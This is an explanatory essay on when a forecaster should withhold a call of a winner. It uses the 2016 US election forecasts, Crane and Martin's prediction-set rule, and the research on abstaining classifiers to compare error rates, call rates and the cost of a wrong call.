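# When to withhold a prediction of the winner, and how to limit the chance of a wrong call

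## What it means to withhold a call

Someone forecasting an election, a sports result or a drug trial can name a winner, publish each candidate's probability of winning, or say that the evidence does not settle the matter. To withhold a call is to give that last answer according to a rule. The forecaster decides in advance how strong the evidence must be before she names a winner, so that the winners she names are seldom wrong. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and the decision desks that project winners for news organisations on election night have all worked out such rules.

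The US presidential election of 8 November 2016 shows why a forecaster might withhold a call. That morning, four widely read forecasts favored the Democrat, Hillary Clinton, over the Republican, Donald Trump. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Crane and Martin, 2017) lists her chances of winning as 72% at FiveThirtyEight, 91% at The New York Times, 98% at The Huffington Post and 99% at the Princeton Election Consortium. Clinton won the national popular vote by 2.1 percentage points but lost the presidency, which is decided by the Electoral College, where most states give all their votes to the candidate who wins the state. Trump won 306 electoral votes to Clinton's 232, according to the polling profession's own review, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues).

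Crane and Martin give 91% for the Times in their introduction and again where they apply their method, but 85% in between. The forecast page of The New York Times (2016), archived as it stood on Election Day, has Clinton at 85% and notes that there would be no more updates. A report from the same day, The Independent's *Final forecast from Nate Silver's 538 ups Clinton's chances of victory*, also has 85%, so that is the figure that applied. Princeton's site had a standing figure of 99%, but Wang (2016), in *Final Projections 2016*, gave 93% on the morning of Election Day under a more cautious assumption about polling error.

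### A name, a probability or a list

A point prediction names exactly one outcome, however weak the evidence. Wang made one on his final page, which listed only Clinton's name for president. A probability forecast gives each outcome a probability and names no winner. Forecasts with the same point prediction can give very different probabilities, as a post-mortem by the forecasting site Votamatic (2016) shows. Every poll-based model had the same best guess, a Clinton win in the same set of states for 323 electoral votes. FiveThirtyEight read the polls as no better for Trump than the others did, but it trusted them less, which widened the range of results it thought possible and pulled Clinton's chance back towards 50%. As a result, the models' estimates of Trump's chance ranged from one in a hundred to more than one in four.

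A prediction set is the list of outcomes the forecaster has not ruled out. In a two-candidate race, she makes a call if the list has one name and abstains if it has both. She first picks an error level, the highest chance of a wrong prediction she will accept, and then removes any candidate whose probability of winning is at or below that level. Crane and Martin applied this method to the 2016 forecasts with an error level of 5%. The results below use the corrected Times figure.

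| Forecaster | Clinton | Trump | Prediction set at a 5% error level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 72% | 28% | Clinton, Trump (abstention) |
| The New York Times | 85% | 15% | Clinton, Trump (abstention) |
| The Huffington Post | 98% | 2% | Clinton (call) |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 1% | Clinton (call) |

The correction changes nothing here, since Trump stays on the Times list at either 9% or 15%. The choice between Princeton's two numbers does matter, because 93% for Clinton would have left Trump at 7%, enough to keep him on the list and result in an abstention instead of a wrong call.

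A forecaster who abstains claims only that neither candidate can yet be ruled out, whereas one who forecasts 50-50 makes the definite claim that their chances are equal. In 2024 Kamala Harris won 50.15% of the 80,000 simulated elections in Nate Silver's final model, as Salon's *Nate Silver's final forecast* (2024) reported, and some commentators complained that the forecasters had given up. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) compares such forecasters to Las Vegas bookmakers, who are still doing their best when they post an even line for two evenly matched teams. At a 5% error level, Silver's 72-28 forecast of 2016 and his even forecast of 2024 would both lead to an abstention, with both candidates on the list of those who can't be ruled out. This list omits information that the probabilities carried, which is the main reason people dispute whether to publish it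 instead of them.

### Where the percentages come from

A statistical model is a set of assumptions about how the data arise and how they bear on the outcome, stated precisely enough to compute with. An election model includes assumptions about how far polls tend to miss, whether a miss in Michigan makes a miss in Wisconsin more likely, and what undecided voters will do. The forecaster uses the model and the polls to calculate a conditional probability, which is the probability of an outcome given the observed data. An example is Clinton's chance of winning given these polls, as opposed to her chance before any polling.

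According to its forecast page, the Huffington Post averaged the polls in each state, then simulated the 2016 election 10 million times with random errors around those averages. Clinton reached the 270 electoral votes she needed in 9.8 million of the simulations, so the forecast gave her a 98% chance of winning. Crane and Martin call such a figure a synthetic frequency because it comes from counting simulated elections, since nobody can hold the 2016 election again to see how often Clinton wins it. The figure can be no better than the assumptions that went into the simulation.

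Princeton's estimate of Clinton's chance of winning depended heavily on one assumption, the likely size of an error common to all the state polls. Two days before the vote, Wang (2016) explained in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* that he reduced the polls to a single margin, the amount by which all of them would have to shift in the same direction to produce a tie. Clinton then led by 2.6 points on this measure. To convert the margin into a probability, he had assumed a common error of less than one point, a choice he called "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". Readers persuaded him that 1.1 points was more reasonable, which put Clinton's chance at about 95%, but he declined to change the calculation so late. The 93% figure for Election Day also assumes 1.1 points, with the margin down to 2.2. Some time after the election, Wang estimated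 in *The New Gilded Age, By The Numbers* that assuming two points would have given her a 68% chance.

So the same method can lead to a call or an abstention, depending on a quantity that the forecaster had to guess from a few past elections. At a 5% error level, a forecaster would call the race if the chance of a win was 99% but withhold the call if it was 91%. Wang thought at the time that the choice barely mattered, because the presidential race was "basically settled" at either figure, and he wrote that activists would do better to work on Senate and House campaigns.

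### Calibration and validity

Forecasters usually defend their percentages by appealing to calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, whatever their subject, about 70% happen. In the discussion under *Election surprise, and Three ways of thinking about probability*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a reader asked what an 80% chance for Clinton could mean. The reply was that someone with a 90% chance has a small but steady lead in the polls, and that over ten elections, or forty years, one might expect the polls to miss by enough for such a candidate to lose.

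Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives the favourite a 72% chance of winning in each of a hundred races. About 28 of those favourites will lose. If only five lost, 72% would have been too low. A reader who treats each forecast as a prediction that the favourite will win will therefore be wrong about 28 times, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Calibration means that favourites win about as often as her probabilities imply, which doesn't by itself make their losses rare.

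A method is valid at the 5% level if, under stated assumptions, the chance that it yields a wrong prediction is at most 5%. A prediction set is wrong only when it leaves out the winner. In a two-candidate race, an abstention includes both candidates, so only a call can be wrong. Suppose the calibrated forecaster has 60 races with a 72% favourite and 40 with a 98% favourite. If she calls every race for the favourite, she can expect 17 or 18 wrong calls. If she calls only the 40 lopsided races and abstains in the rest, she can expect fewer than one. Her probabilities and their calibration are the same in both cases.

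The drawback is that 60 of the 100 races get no call. A forecaster who listed both candidates in every race would satisfy any error level, but nobody would learn anything from her, so validity alone is not enough reason to choose a method. Validity also requires something like calibration, at least at the extremes. If the 98% favourites actually lose one time in five, a forecaster who calls their 40 races will be wrong in 8 of the 100, well over her 5% limit.

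Crane and Martin also object to relying on calibration alone. Silver was praised for naming the winners of 2008 and 2012, and after the favourite lost in 2016, the biostatistician Rafael Irizarry declared that Silver had, statistically speaking, got it right again. They ask whether an analysis that counts as correct whether the favourite wins or loses could ever be incorrect. It could, but showing this would take a long run of forecasts, and presidential elections come once every four years. *Election surprise, and Three ways of thinking about probability* takes a middle position that seems right. The defeat of a favourite does not refute a probability of 70% or 90%, but nonsampling error, the polling error that does not come from chance in who is sampled, has causes, and a forecaster who dismisses the result as an unlikely event will not find them.

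### Crane and Martin's diagnosis

Crane and Martin ask whether the analyses behind the 2016 forecasts were effective, rather than whether the forecasts were right or wrong. They think one must be able to judge effectiveness before the result is in, and they set out principles for doing so: the data must be relevant to the question, the model must be sound for those data, and the prediction must be valid given the model.

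Polls are relevant to an election to the extent that their respondents resemble the people who vote, and answer truthfully. Kennedy and colleagues found that many state polls in 2016 had too many college graduates, who leaned to Clinton, and did not adjust for it. They also found a real late shift towards Trump. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week, and these voters favoured him by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states.

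Wang responded to the defeat by saying that the state polls had been off. Crane and Martin reject this defense. They argue that polls are the forecaster's data, that a forecaster who blames them is like a physicist who blames an electron, and that the fault lies in a model that allowed too little for polling error. The Huffington Post's state figures support their argument. HuffPost had Clinton ahead by 6.7 points in Michigan, 6.2 in Wisconsin and 4.5 in Pennsylvania and, leaving national trends aside, gave her more than a 99% chance in each. Trump won all three, by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

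Their favourite example of a neglected possibility, a "hidden" Trump vote, has held up less well. They suggest that forecasters should have allowed for Trump supporters who would not admit their choice to a pollster. Kennedy and colleagues tested for this in several ways and found no evidence of it, apart from one result that might reflect either misreporting or late decisions. The argument does not depend on the example, though, because the same review found that the direction in which polls miss is close to a coin flip from one election to the next. A forecaster can hardly correct for such a miss in advance, but she can allow for one in either direction, which makes her less likely to call a winner.

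Crane and Martin insist that a percentage becomes a prediction only when someone interprets it. On 24 October Silver had Clinton at 83 to 85% and wrote that she would "probably" become president. On Election Day, by their account, he had her at 72% and thought her "most likely" to win. The wording doesn't make clear which claim was stronger. They add that he didn't have to pick a winner and could reasonably have declared the race "too close to call". The state polls would have supported that decision. One well-known average of them, which Kennedy and colleagues cite, had Clinton ahead in the Electoral College by 272 to 266, so a single state could reverse the result.

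Even with the option to withhold a call, the Huffington Post and Princeton would have made a wrong call at the 5% level, as Crane and Martin acknowledge. The method is valid only relative to the model it uses, and the Huffington Post's model gave Trump a 2% chance of winning, while Princeton's gave him 1%.

### Why only small probabilities count

Crane and Martin justify ruling out a possible winner by appealing to Cournot's principle, named after the French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot (1801–1877). The statistician Glenn Shafer states it as "An event with very small probability will not happen." *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (Galvan, 2024) states it in terms of high probability instead, saying that an event with probability close to 1 will almost certainly occur in a single trial. The paper describes the principle as one of the oldest answers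 to the question of how the mathematics of probability connects with the world.

The phrase "in a single trial" makes it useful for elections. A probability of 40% gives no guidance about what will happen on a single occasion, and Crane and Martin would not use it to predict that the event won't happen. They would make that prediction at a probability of 0.1%. They don't interpret probabilities in the middle of the scale, so they avoid the old dispute over whether 72% is a frequency, a degree of belief or a betting price.

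Defenders of the principle apply it only to an event that someone has singled out beforehand, as everyone had singled out a Trump victory. This restriction is their answer to the objection that very improbable things happen constantly. Any particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses, for example, has a minute probability, yet anyone who tosses a coin a hundred times gets one. With this restriction, a forecaster can also use the principle to decide when to give up a model. Trump's victory counts heavily against Princeton's model, which gave it a probability of 1%, but not against FiveThirtyEight's, which gave it 28%. Wang (2016) drew the same conclusion about his own model in *Looking ahead*, written the day after the vote, where he said that he had misjudged the size of the error common to the polls by a factor of five.

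The principle does not specify how small a probability must be to count as negligible. The mathematician Émile Borel considered a one-in-a-million chance impossible on the human scale. Crane and Martin illustrate the idea with one in a thousand, but their election example uses one in twenty, and at that level the supposedly negligible event happens fairly often. A call made at the 5% level is much less than practically certain, and whether it is good enough depends on how serious a wrong call would be.

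## Choosing which error to limit, and how far

A forecaster who promises to be wrong at most 5% of the time has to say what that 5% is a share of. She might have any of four quantities in mind:

- the overall error rate, which is wrong calls as a share of all cases, abstentions included;
- the error among calls, which is wrong calls as a share of the calls she makes;
- the chance of error in a particular case, which is the probability, given the evidence about one race, that a call there would be wrong (2% if the favourite has a 98% chance);
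- the chance of any error in a slate, which is the probability of at least one wrong call in a whole group of races, such as all the congressional seats at stake on one night.

### Counting abstentions or leaving them out

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) discusses when to use the overall error rate and when to use the error among calls for systems that can decline to answer, for example in medical diagnosis. A patient who has received a diagnosis wants to know how often the system's diagnoses are wrong, which is the error among calls. Someone comparing whole systems needs the overall error rate, because they have to count every case, including those that will get no answer.

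A simple identity connects the two:

overall error rate = call rate × error among calls

A forecaster who calls 40 of 100 races and gets 5% of those calls wrong has an overall error rate of 40% × 5%, or 2%. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) uses the same relation to define the error rate among calls as the overall error rate divided by the call rate. The two error rates can differ widely when calls are rare. If the forecaster calls only 10% of races and gets half of those calls wrong, her overall error rate is 10% × 50%, or 5%. She has met a 5% limit on overall error, but in two-candidate races her calls were no more accurate than coin tosses.

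Validity, as Crane and Martin define it, limits the overall error rate, which is the chance of a wrong prediction before anyone has seen the polls. The coin-tossing forecaster would satisfy this condition. Their rule guarantees more than validity requires, at least in a two-candidate race where the model is right. It applies the 5% limit to each race separately, using that race's polls, so each call has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The error rate among calls is the average of these chances, so it can't exceed 5% either. A limit on the average alone would still allow some very risky calls.

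The calibrated forecaster in the earlier example has 100 races, 40 with a 98% favourite and 60 with a 72% favourite. To show how much the choice matters, the table gives the most races she can call while keeping each quantity, taken separately, within 5%. The row for the slate assumes that the races are independent.

| Quantity kept within 5% | Calls for 98% favourites | Calls for 72% favourites | Expected wrong calls | Overall error rate | Error among calls |
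|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any error in the slate | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04% | 2% |
| Chance of error in each case | 40 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8% | 2% |
| Error among calls | 40 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Overall error rate | 40 | 15 | 5.0 | 5.0% | 9.1% |

The same 5% limit permits from 2 to 55 calls, depending on what she limits. If she limits the error among calls, the average error of the 40 safe calls is so far below 5% that she can also call five races in which she has a 28% chance of being wrong. Someone who reads one of those five calls cannot tell it from the safe ones. Similarly, a patient who hears only the average error of a diagnostic system cannot tell whether her own case is much riskier than the average. When people act on individual calls, as a candidate does when deciding whether to concede, the forecaster should limit the chance of error in each case.

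### A whole slate of races

Even with a strict limit on the chance of error in each race, errors can accumulate over many races. Suppose a forecaster calls all 435 US House races, each with a 0.5% chance of error, and the errors are independent. She can expect about 2.2 wrong calls (435 × 0.005). The chance that every call is right is 0.995^435, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one wrong call is about 89%.

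To bring that 89% down to 5%, she would need a chance of error of about one in 8,500 in each race. Dividing the 5% by the number of races is even simpler and gives about one in 8,700. This works whether or not the errors are independent, because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Few forecasters would want a limit this strict, since it would delay or prevent calls in many races.

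Election errors are rarely independent, because a poll or model that is wrong about the electorate in one district is probably wrong about it in others. Correlation leaves the expected number of wrong calls unchanged at 2.2 but concentrates them in fewer elections. If the forecaster's methods work perfectly in 19 elections out of 20, and in the twentieth a common error gives each of her calls a 10% chance of being wrong, each call still has a 0.5% chance of error on average. The chance of at least one wrong call on a given night falls from 89% to about 5%, but on the bad night she can expect 43 or 44.

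The Huffington Post's 2016 state forecasts show the danger of ignoring correlation between errors. They gave Clinton a more than 99% chance of winning each of Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and she lost all three. If the errors in those states had been independent, those figures would have implied a chance of less than one in a million of that happening. Correlation also makes a good record harder to interpret. The forecaster in the imagined example would probably get all 435 races right at her first election, and quite possibly at her first ten, without learning anything about the election in which her methods fail.

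The figure of 2.2 wrong calls also assumes that every call only just meets the standard. American television networks commonly ask for 99.5% certainty before they project a winner, but their decision desks call most races with far more than that, because most races are not close. Where one party regularly wins by 30 points, the evidence becomes overwhelming very early. Votes also arrive in batches, so a single large county can move a candidate from well below the threshold to well above it. Suppose the chance of error is one in 100,000 in 400 of the 435 races, and only the other 35 are called right at the threshold. The expected number of wrong calls falls to about 0.18, and the chance of at least one, if errors are independent, to about 16%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 35 close races, where a stricter threshold would also delay calls the most.

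### What a wrong call costs

The choice of 5% or 0.5% has so far been arbitrary. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, showed how to derive the number from the consequences of the decision. He was working on machines that read printed characters, where poor printing or electrical noise could make one letter look like another. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), he assigned a weight to each consequence of the machine's decisions and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), became the standard reference for rules that allow abstention.

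For an election, let a right call cost nothing, a wrong call cost w and an abstention cost a. If the favourite has probability p of winning, a call for the favourite is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)w. An abstention costs a whoever wins. The forecaster should therefore call when

(1 − p)w < a, which is the same as p > 1 − a/w.

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a wrong call is than an abstention, so the forecaster can work out the threshold from that ratio or the ratio from a threshold she already uses. If she thinks a wrong call is 20 times as bad, she should call above 95%. If she already uses a threshold of 99.5%, then a/w is 0.005, and she is treating a wrong call as 200 times as bad as waiting. A threshold of 99% implies 100 times as bad, and 99.9% implies 1,000 times. So a forecaster who can't decide whether a wrong call is 100 or 200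 times as bad as waiting only has to choose between 99% and 99.5%. A newspaper that considered a wrong call only three times as bad as having no answer would have had a threshold of about 67%, so it should have called the 2016 race for Clinton on Silver's 72%.

Under this rule, a forecaster in a two-candidate race should always name someone if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for a wrong call, because the favourite always has at least a 50% chance of winning. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) and *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (Balsubramani, 2016) derive the same limit of one half in other ways. Balsubramani also notes that if abstaining carries no penalty, the best policy is always to abstain.

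One kind of wrong call can be worse than another. Declaring a useless drug effective, for example, may do much more harm than giving up on a drug that works. Suppose the first mistake costs a company 20 times as much as running another trial, and the second costs 5 times as much as a trial. The company should declare the drug effective only if the chance that it is useless is below 1/20, and useless only if the chance that it works is below 1/5. If the probability that the drug works is between 20% and 95%, the company should run another trial. As the price of a trial rises, the two thresholds move towards each other until they meet. Pietraszek shows that abstention stops being worthwhile when its cost reaches the product of the two error costs divided by their sum, which in this case is 100/25, or four times the present price of a trial.

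Chow's 1970 paper also relates the error rate to the abstention rate. Each time a forecaster slightly relaxes her threshold, she adds calls that all have about the same chance of error. Her overall error rate rises by that chance multiplied by the share of all races she has newly called. In the 100-race example, the 98% favourites contribute 40% × 2%, or 0.8%. Calling the 72% favourites as well adds 60% × 28%, or 16.8%, for a total of 17.6%. She can calculate this before any race has a result because it uses only the number of races at each probability. The calculation is therefore only as accurate as her probabilities, and if her model is overconfident, the error rate she calculates will be too low.

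### A price, a cap or a floor

Chow's rule requires a penalty for abstention, which is often unknown. A news organisation would have to compare lost credibility with lost viewers. In Pietraszek's simulations, the penalty he assigned to abstention strongly affected how many cases went unanswered, and he concluded that the method would be hard to use where someone had to estimate it. He proposed two alternatives that don't require a penalty. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares all three formulations.

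| Formulation | What the forecaster fixes | What she then seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Price on abstention | The cost of abstaining and of a wrong call | The lowest expected cost |
| Cap on error | The highest acceptable error among calls | The highest call rate |
| Floor on the call rate | The lowest acceptable call rate | The lowest error among calls |

Pietraszek suggests the cap for medical tests that must reach a given standard. The floor suits an organisation that passes unanswered cases to human experts with limited time. If 100 cases arrive every hour and the experts can deal with 20, the system can abstain on at most 20% of cases.

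Franc and colleagues proved that the three formulations share the same class of optimal rules. In each, the forecaster ranks the cases by the chance that a call for the favourite would be wrong, calls those below some cutoff and abstains above it. To see why, suppose a rule calls a race with a 10% chance of error and abstains in one with a 3% chance. If the forecaster abstains in the riskier race and calls the safer one instead, she makes as many calls as before and expects fewer to be wrong. She can improve any rule this way until all its calls are safer than its abstentions. Balsubramani reached a similar result for forecasters who combine several predictors and want protection against the worst outcomes consistent with those predictors' past accuracy. The best achievable trade-off is the same whether abstentions are penalized or limited in number.

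Although the formulations share a form, they set the cutoff differently, so they are not interchangeable in practice. Giving a wrong call weight w and an abstention weight a sets the cutoff at a/w in every race, regardless of the other races. With a cap on the error among calls, the cutoff depends on the whole mix. In the 100-race example, a 5% cap led the forecaster to call a few races with a 28% chance of error. She would do the same if she thought a wrong call only about 3.6 times as bad as an abstention, although a 5% limit on each race would imply a ratio of 20. If the 60 closer races had 90% favourites instead, the same cap would allow her to call 24 of them, and the implied ratio would be 10. Having more easy races does not seem a good reason to find a wrong call in a difficult one more acceptable. A forecaster with any idea of how bad wrong calls and abstentions are would do better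 to start from that and treat the average error as a check.

In this example, the cap also leaves her no basis for choosing which five of the 60 races at 72% to call. Franc and colleagues break such ties at random, so she would call each of the 60 with a probability of about 9%. A decision desk could not defend drawing lots on air, but the problem mostly disappears with real races because their probabilities are seldom exactly equal.

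All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tested its method on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. Franc and colleagues point out that the optimal rules need only a score that puts the cases in the right order, so a forecaster who is equally overconfident everywhere can correct the problem by moving her cutoff. But if, for example, her model overrates one party, the order will be wrong. Requiring more certainty for that party's candidates than for their opponents would help to correct the order.

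No cutoff will help with a race unlike any in the data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is novel. A model may give a confident answer in a novel case because it has learned only from cases of another kind. If a candidate dies two weeks before the vote, a forecaster may have good reason to abstain even though her model gives the favourite a 99% chance. She needs a separate test of whether the race resembles those the model learned from.

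### Reporting the call rate

A forecaster who never calls a winner satisfies any limit on error, so a limit means little without a call rate. Crane and Martin give an example in which the polls carry no information and each candidate has a 50% chance of winning. At any error level below one half, their prediction set always contains both candidates, so it is never wrong, and they describe it as valid only "in a trivial way". Limiting the error rate among calls doesn't solve this, because with no calls the rate is zero divided by zero.

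Partial abstention can mislead in the same way. The forecaster with 100 races has an expected error rate of 2% among her calls whether she calls all 40 of the 98% favourites or just one of them. Readers who see only the 2% cannot tell whether she calls enough races to be useful, so she should report her call rate beside any limit on error.

With both figures, readers can decide for themselves how to weigh wrong calls against abstentions. Suppose one forecaster calls 40 of 100 races and gets 2% of those calls wrong, while another calls 90 and gets 6% wrong. The second makes 50 more calls, with 4.6 more expected errors. A reader who considers a wrong call less than about 11 times as bad as an abstention should prefer the second forecaster, and otherwise the first.

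## A rule for use when one model is trusted

Crane and Martin's rule for turning probabilities into calls, which produced the 2016 prediction sets, is meant for a forecaster who has settled on a single model. Write x for the polling data, y for a possible outcome and π_x(y) for the probability the model gives to y when the polls show x. Her prediction set keeps every outcome whose probability is above α:

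Π_x(α) = {y : π_x(y) > α}.

For the four 2016 forecasts, an α of 5% gave two abstentions and two wrong calls. At 1%, The Huffington Post would also have abstained, because it gave Trump a 2% chance, but Princeton would still have called the race, because its 1% is not above the threshold. Below 1%, all four would have abstained. FiveThirtyEight would have called the race only at an α of 28% or more. A good α is easy to find once the result is known, so the rule has to be justified by how often it produces wrong calls.

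### Why its errors are limited

In symbols, the rule is valid at level α if

P(Y is not in Π_X(α)) ≤ α.

The capitals X and Y stand for the polls and the outcome before anyone has seen either, and P is the forecaster's model. Crane and Martin's Proposition 1 gives a condition that guarantees this:

P(π_X(Y) ≤ α) ≤ α.

Here π_X(Y) is the probability the forecast gave to the eventual winner, which for FiveThirtyEight in 2016 was 28%. Proposition 1 holds because the winner is missing from the list exactly when that probability is α or less, so the two inequalities describe the same event. The proposition is little more than a restatement, but it doesn't require π to be a probability. A forecaster could score the candidates in any way, provided that eventual winners scored 5% or less at most 5% of the time.

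Proposition 2 shows that a model's own conditional probabilities meet the condition if α is small enough. Start with one particular set of polls. The chance that the winner is someone the rule has dropped is the sum of the probabilities of everyone it has dropped. The chance of error before the polls come in is the average of that sum over all the polls that might appear:

P(π_X(Y) ≤ α) = E[sum of π_X(y) over every y with π_X(y) ≤ α].

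If the rule never drops more than one outcome, the sum has at most one term. That term is at most α, because otherwise the rule would have kept the outcome, so the average of these sums can't exceed α either. The argument fails with two dropped outcomes, since each could have a probability of 4%, making the sum 8%.

Crane and Martin therefore define a constant A that marks how large α can be before this might happen. For each possible set of polls, they take the second smallest of the outcomes' positive probabilities. A is the lowest of these values across all possible sets of polls. If α is below A, at most one outcome with a positive probability can fall at or below the threshold, whatever the polls show.

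In a two-candidate race, the second smallest probability is the favourite's, so it is at least one half. A is therefore also at least one half, and an α of 5% is well below that. At an α of 50%, the rule could drop both candidates in an even race and leave an empty list, which is bound to be wrong.

A can be far smaller in a race with more candidates. If some possible poll would leave two minor candidates with a 1% chance each, A is at most 1%, and Proposition 2 gives no guarantee at a 5% error level. Crane and Martin note that the condition may still hold for α above A, but a forecaster would have to check this for her own model.

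### A poll of 1,000 voters

Crane and Martin illustrate the rule with a race between Clinton and Trump and a single poll in which everyone answers. Their model converts Trump's share of the poll, t, into his chance of winning with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1:

π(Trump) = e^(λ(t − 0.5)) / (1 + e^(λ(t − 0.5))).

The constant λ, set to 10, controls how steeply the curve rises. If 470 of 1,000 respondents support Trump, t is 0.47 and the exponent is 10 × (−0.03), or −0.3. Since e^(−0.3) is about 0.741, Trump's chance of winning is 0.741/1.741, or about 42.6%, and Clinton's is 57.4%. Both are far above 5%, so the forecaster abstains, even though Clinton leads the poll by six points.

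To find when she would make a call, set Trump's chance to 5% and solve for t:

t = 0.5 − (1/10) × ln(0.95/0.05) = 0.5 − 0.294 = 0.206.

She calls the race for Clinton if Trump's share is about 20.6% or lower and, by symmetry, for Trump if it is about 79.4% or higher.

How often this happens depends on which polls are likely. Crane and Martin assume that, before the poll, every level of support for Trump from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which makes every poll share equally likely too. The two ranges in which she makes a call then cover 2 × 20.6%, or about 41% of races. Her overall error rate is the chance that a call is wrong, averaged over those ranges. For calls to Clinton, that means integrating Trump's chance of winning from a share of 0 to a share of 0.206, and doubling the result covers the calls to Trump:

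overall error rate = 2 × ∫ e^(10(t − 0.5)) / (1 + e^(10(t − 0.5))) dt, from t = 0 to t = 0.206.

The expression inside the integral is the derivative of (1/10) × ln(1 + e^(10(t − 0.5))), so the integral comes to

2 × (1/10) × [ln(1 + e^(−2.944)) − ln(1 + e^(−5))] = 0.2 × (0.0513 − 0.0067) = 0.0089.

She is wrong in about 0.9% of all races. She makes a call in 41.1% of races, so about 2.2% of her calls are wrong (0.0089/0.411). Under the same model, a forecaster who always named the poll leader would be wrong in about 14% of races.

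The overall error rate is so far below 5% because only a call right at the threshold has a 5% chance of being wrong. A forecaster who cared only about overall error could use a much looser threshold. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that, for a given overall error rate, the lists of possible outcomes are shortest on average when they include every outcome with a probability above one common cutoff, set so that the error rate just meets the limit. In the polling example, the cutoff would be about 22.6%. The forecaster would then call 75% of races and be wrong in 5% of all races, but 6.6% of her calls would be wrong, and the closest ones would have a nearly 23% chance of being wrong.

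### How much depends on λ

Crane and Martin chose the logistic curve separately from the rest of the model, and it gives much less certain predictions than the poll alone would. If the 1,000 respondents were a random sample of the people who will vote, and none of them changed their minds, a result of 470 for Trump would put the chance that Clinton was really ahead at about 97%, which would be enough for a call. The curve lowers it to 57%, so it must account for errors other than random sampling error.

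With λ at 10, the formula above allows for a great deal of error. If the actual vote share equals the poll share plus a random error that follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the formula gives exactly Trump's chance of getting more than half the vote. The standard deviation of the error, a measure of its typical size, is about 1.81/λ in a candidate's share and twice that in the lead. With λ at 10, the lead in the poll would typically be off by 36 points. In December 2016 the Princeton Election Consortium put the error that FiveThirtyEight had assumed that year at about four points, which corresponds to a λ of about 91.

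Crane and Martin justify a relatively large λ by saying that a candidate with 60% in an informative poll should be close to certain of winning. Their λ of 10 gives that candidate only a 73% chance. Reaching 95% would require a λ of about 29, and reaching 99% would require about 46. The table varies only λ, with α fixed at 5% and every poll share equally likely.

| λ | Typical error in the lead | Trump's chance with 470 of 1,000 | Highest Trump share at which she calls for Clinton | Call rate | Overall error rate | Error among calls |
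|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 points | 42.6% | 20.6% | 41% | 0.89% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 18 points | 35.4% | 35.3% | 71% | 0.51% | 0.73% |
| 50 | 7.3 points | 18.2% | 44.1% | 88% | 0.21% | 0.23% |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 4.7% | 47.1% | 94% | 0.10% | 0.11% |

A steeper curve leaves fewer races in doubt, so the call rate rises and the error rates fall. If λ is below about 5.9, the forecaster never makes a call, even if every respondent supports the same candidate. With the poll of 470 to 530, the forecaster abstains until λ reaches about 98 and calls the race for Clinton after that. With FiveThirtyEight's four-point error, Trump would have a 6% chance of winning and the forecaster would narrowly abstain.

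The call rates also depend on treating a poll with 5% for Trump as just as likely as one with 48%, which is unrealistic for a presidential election. If poll shares always fell between 40% and 60%, a forecaster with λ at 10 would make no calls. With λ at 100, she would call about 71% of races and make a wrong call in 0.5% of all races. So the figures of 41% and 0.9% illustrate the calculation but are a poor guide to how the rule would perform in practice.

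The curve also doesn't depend on the size of the poll. Trump's chance is 42.6% whether he has 47 supporters out of 100 or 4,700 out of 10,000. This is reasonable if most of the error comes from nonresponse or a misjudged electorate, which a larger sample doesn't fix. But random sampling error matters more in small polls, so a forecaster should use a lower λ for them.

### More than two candidates

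A primary might have six candidates, one with an 80% chance of winning and five with 4% each. At α = 5%, the rule compares each of the five with the threshold separately, drops them all and calls the race for the favourite. The five have a combined 20% chance of winning, so the call is four times as likely to be wrong as the forecaster meant to allow. Proposition 2 does not cover this race, because the second smallest probability is 4%, below α.

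If the favourite has a 75% chance of winning and five others have 5% each, the rule drops the five and calls the favourite, with a 25% chance of a wrong call. If 25 candidates are evenly matched, each has a 4% chance, so the rule drops all of them.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in crowded races. Suppose a forecaster covers 100 races, of which 90 have two candidates with chances of 99% and 1%, and ten resemble the six-candidate primary. If she calls them all, she expects 0.9 wrong calls in the first group and two in the second. Her overall error rate is 2.9%, within the 5% limit, but one in five of her calls in the crowded races will be wrong. In *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) object for this reason to using the same cutoff for easy and hard cases, even when the probabilities are exactly right.

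The forecaster can fix this by limiting the total probability of the outcomes she drops to α. She sorts the outcomes from least to most likely and drops them in that order until the next one would exceed the limit. In the six-candidate race she can drop one outsider, for a total of 4%, but a second would bring the total to 8%, which is above α. Five candidates remain, so she abstains. Because the five outsiders are tied, Romano and colleagues would choose at random which one to drop. She could also keep all five, since she would abstain either way.

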